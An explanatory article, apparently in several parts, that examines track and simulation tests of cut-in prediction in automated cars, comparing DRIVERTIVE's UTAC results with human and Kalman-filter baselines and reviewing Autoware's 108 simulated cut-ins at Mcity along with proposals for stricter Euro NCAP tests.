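With the easier timing, a car could brake fairly gently after any of the three delays. With the harder timing, a car with the Kalman filter's delay would have to brake almost as hard as it can on a dry road, while DRIVERTIVE could brake at about half that rate. A dummy that changed lane faster would make both timings more severe.

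The averages are given without their spread or the number of runs behind them. If the testers divided the 76 tests evenly among the 12 configurations in the newsletter, each cut-in set-up would have had about six runs, split between two timings. The single run's 0.5 seconds differs from the 0.77-second average by almost as much as the system's lead over people, so a few more runs could have changed that lead noticeably.

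### Why the lead over people was smaller than on video

The 1.08-second figure comes from the group's earlier video experiment; no volunteer drove on the track or watched the dummy. The 300-millisecond lead therefore compares a car's response to a dummy with people's responses to video of real traffic.

On the video recordings, the same type of network had recognised lane changes 0.65 seconds after they began, 0.43 seconds sooner than the volunteers. The track result was only 0.12 seconds slower than the network's video result. Onboard processing time, which the video figures exclude, could account for much of the difference.

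The ResNet101 trained to predict had a much larger lead of 1.03 seconds and recognised almost half of the lane changes before they started. The dummy had no turn signal and no slow lorry ahead of it, and it drove straight until its program made it turn. Even a perfect predictor could have used little except the layout of the track and earlier runs.

Official accounts of the project give larger leads. *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, on the EU's research website CORDIS, puts the lead over people at 400 milliseconds and mentions it alongside the UTAC tests, but the number fits the video result better. *Safer human-vehicle interactions come from user-centric tested approaches*, also on CORDIS, gives a lead of about half a second and says the system is one second faster than "current systems". The measured lead of 0.8 seconds was over the group's own Kalman filter, which is a reasonable baseline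 for research but doesn't establish how fast commercial cars were.

### UTAC's comparison with other cars

UTAC compared DRIVERTIVE with commercial cars. In the report that Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues quote, UTAC rated DRIVERTIVE best for the distance it kept from the dummy in cut-ins and found that it drove more smoothly than the others. It was also the only vehicle to avoid any collision "fully autonomously" with the harder timing. Other cars may also have avoided the dummy with the easier timing.

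The paper describes the other cars only as manufacturers' vehicles with automated driving functions. It doesn't name them or say how many there were or how many runs each made, and it calls the comparison qualitative. Readers therefore can't tell whether DRIVERTIVE beat the best cars of 2020 or a few with basic cruise control. It is also unclear whether the other cars could steer around the dummy or only brake.

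Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues describe UTAC as an independent Euro NCAP tester, but it also took part in the BRAVE project. According to CORDIS, UTAC led the project's work on test protocols and presented the resulting proposals to regulators. According to BRAVE, it also advised the Alcalá group on refining the prototype. A tester with no role in the project would have been more convincing, though UTAC's involvement doesn't make its measurements wrong.

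The preparation was probably also unequal. After the February campaign, the Alcalá group could adjust its car for the kind of test it would face in July. A manufacturer has to tune a car for all the roads its customers use, and may accept a later response to reduce false alarms.

DRIVERTIVE also scored full points in the tests that have a Euro NCAP equivalent. Among the cut-in tests, these include the 50/10 braking test but not the steering set-up. UTAC noted that the scoring rules were written for automatic emergency braking, so the points are evidence that the car avoided a crash but don't indicate whether it predicted one.

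### What a staged cut-in leaves out

Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues themselves criticize the tests. The dummy moves along a rigid, programmed path, always looks the same and doesn't react to the ego vehicle. It is also the only other road user, in an open area with nothing in the background. Some of this makes the test easier than real traffic, because a radar has few other objects to confuse with the dummy and a camera has a clear view of its outline. But without a turn signal or surrounding traffic, a predictor lacks the evidence it would use before the lane change begins.

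If the speeds, the path and the dummy's appearance hardly change between tests, a network can also overfit to them, or an engineer can tune the car to them. The car might then respond perfectly to this dummy but still be slow to recognise a van that merges gradually in heavy traffic.

Fleet.ie's *Euro NCAP reveals fatal flaws in trailer underrun safety that cost* describes a related problem with emergency braking. Euro NCAP drove cars towards the standard dummy and towards real commercial trailers. All of the cars used both a camera and radar, but older systems had trouble identifying stationary lorries and trailers. The same could happen with cut-ins, since a lorry looks very different from the dummy to both sensors.

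The test rules can even prevent a car from using a correct prediction. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues explain that the ego vehicle may not change its speed or path until the last moment, because the two vehicles must meet at the planned distance. A car that predicted the cut-in and slowed down three seconds early would spoil the run, although that might be the safest response on a motorway.

The pedestrian tests show how much a single cue can help prediction. In one test, a dummy pedestrian turned its head towards the car before crossing. DRIVERTIVE recognised the face, treated it as a sign that the pedestrian wanted to cross, and braked from 40 km/h to stop 6 to 7 metres away. In another test, a dummy stepped out from behind a parked car. DRIVERTIVE could respond only once the dummy came into view, and stopped 3 centimetres away. Prediction did not help in that test, and the researchers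 concluded that 40 km/h was the limit for a safe stop in that situation. The dummy car in the cut-in tests was visible throughout, but it gave no cue comparable to the turning head.

The cut-in tests also didn't measure false alarms. Both set-ups ended in a cut-in, so a system that braked for every car on the ramp would have done well. The closest test of false alarms took place at a junction, where the dummy approached from the side and then turned away without entering the ego vehicle's path. DRIVERTIVE slowed down, detected the turn about two seconds later and returned to its original speed. The two vehicles stayed about 4 metres apart. This response was sensible given the uncertainty, but the test doesn't give a false-alarm rate for motorway traffic.

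### Proposals for better tests

Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues propose making the tests harder to learn by randomly varying the dummies' paths and changing their appearance and speed. They also want several dummies on the track at once, more realistic surroundings and a dummy car with working turn signals. They suggest breaking off some cut-ins halfway, so that a car has to recognise when it doesn't need to brake. People could provide real interaction by taking part through a simulator, where a mistake can't hurt anyone.

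BRAVE's newsletter also recommends giving points for smooth driving, which could reward early prediction directly. However, the car could earn those points only if the rule against responding early were removed.

According to CORDIS, UTAC presented four proposals from the track tests to groups working on regulation and on Euro NCAP. Some later Euro NCAP rules resemble what the project asked for:

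- A December 2024 draft from Euro NCAP on frontal collisions includes an overtaking scenario with a second vehicle, so the ego vehicle no longer faces a single dummy in every test.
- The same draft uses pedestrian dummies with moving limbs, as BRAVE had recommended, but it follows a standard from 2018, two years before the UTAC tests.
- The October 2025 protocol from Euro NCAP (2025) defines automatic emergency steering, the response that DRIVERTIVE used when the left lane was free.
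- ETSC's *Wide differences” in safety of driver assistance systems says Euro NCAP* (2024) reports stricter requirements for monitoring the driver, a subject on which BRAVE had also made proposals.

None of this shows that the project influenced Euro NCAP, which had its own reasons to update its tests. An overtaking scenario with two vehicles is also very different from a cut-in in dense traffic. There is no clear evidence that Euro NCAP has adopted aborted cut-ins or a dummy car with turn signals, the two changes that would be most useful for testing lane-change prediction.

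### Autoware in 108 simulated cut-ins

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) covers far more variations of the cut-in but leaves out the sensors. It assesses Autoware.Universe, open-source software designed to drive a car without human supervision under set conditions. All the cut-in runs took place in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The researchers gave the software the exact position and speed of the other vehicle, so the runs tested its decisions, not whether it could recognise a cut-in.

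The test covered 36 combinations of gap and relative speed, each run three times, for a total of 108 runs. The combinations were based on 11,701 cut-ins in recorded traffic, with more weight on difficult ones. The simulated car normally drove at 30 km/h. It never collided, and in 98 runs it began to brake at the moment the other vehicle started to move sideways, which is faster than a car with real sensors could respond.

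Liu and colleagues rated 98 of the 108 runs (91%) as "ultra-conservative", meaning that the software kept a considerably longer minimum time to collision than a reference driver would have kept by braking instantly. The share was lower, at 78.7%, on a combined rating for the part of the manoeuvre before the other car had moved in.

Another measure compares the smallest gap during the run with the gap at the start. On this measure only 20 runs were ultra-conservative, while 15 were "assertive" and 3 "aggressive". Many runs began with less than 2 metres between the vehicles, so even an immediate response left little room.

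The software's braking hardly varied with the danger. It averaged between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s² in every run, although the braking needed ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². An average of 2 m/s² is moderate, but it is excessive when only a tenth of that is needed. A graded response is meant to avoid such uniform braking. After the cut-in, the car took about 15 seconds to regain 90% of its earlier speed. The scenario has only one other vehicle, so the test couldn't measure the effect on traffic behind.

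The runs may also have been easier than their risk labels suggest, which would make the absence of collisions weaker evidence for the software. Liu and colleagues classed at least 70 of them as medium or high risk, which by their own limits means that the car should have needed to brake at 1.96 m/s² or more. But the required braking they calculated from the runs exceeded 2 m/s² only twice. In the most demanding run, the calculated requirement was 4.88 m/s², yet the software braked at an average of about 2 m/s² and didn't crash. Either the calculated figure is too high or the software briefly braked harder than the average shows.

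Autoware had a perfect record in a set of cut-in tests but did much worse where it had to anticipate other drivers. When a vehicle merged into a roundabout ahead of it, it collided in 46% of runs. Liu and colleagues found that the software relied on its right of way and responded only once the other vehicle had entered its path. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 kinds of test. In simulated city traffic, it crashed about once every 330 miles (530 kilometres), roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

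The researchers also ran tests on the real Mcity track, but none was designed to test cut-ins. A Tesla Model 3 passed ten tests in which a dummy car turned left across its path or a dummy child stepped into the road. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove on the empty track among virtual cars that responded to its movements, and it collided with some of them.

Mixing a real car with virtual traffic could address several of the Alcalá group's criticisms. A virtual car could signal, start to cut in because of a slow lorry ahead, and then turn back, without putting anyone at risk. The Mcity system can insert virtual cars into the camera image, but a car like DRIVERTIVE would also need matching radar echoes, including realistic ghosts and missing targets.
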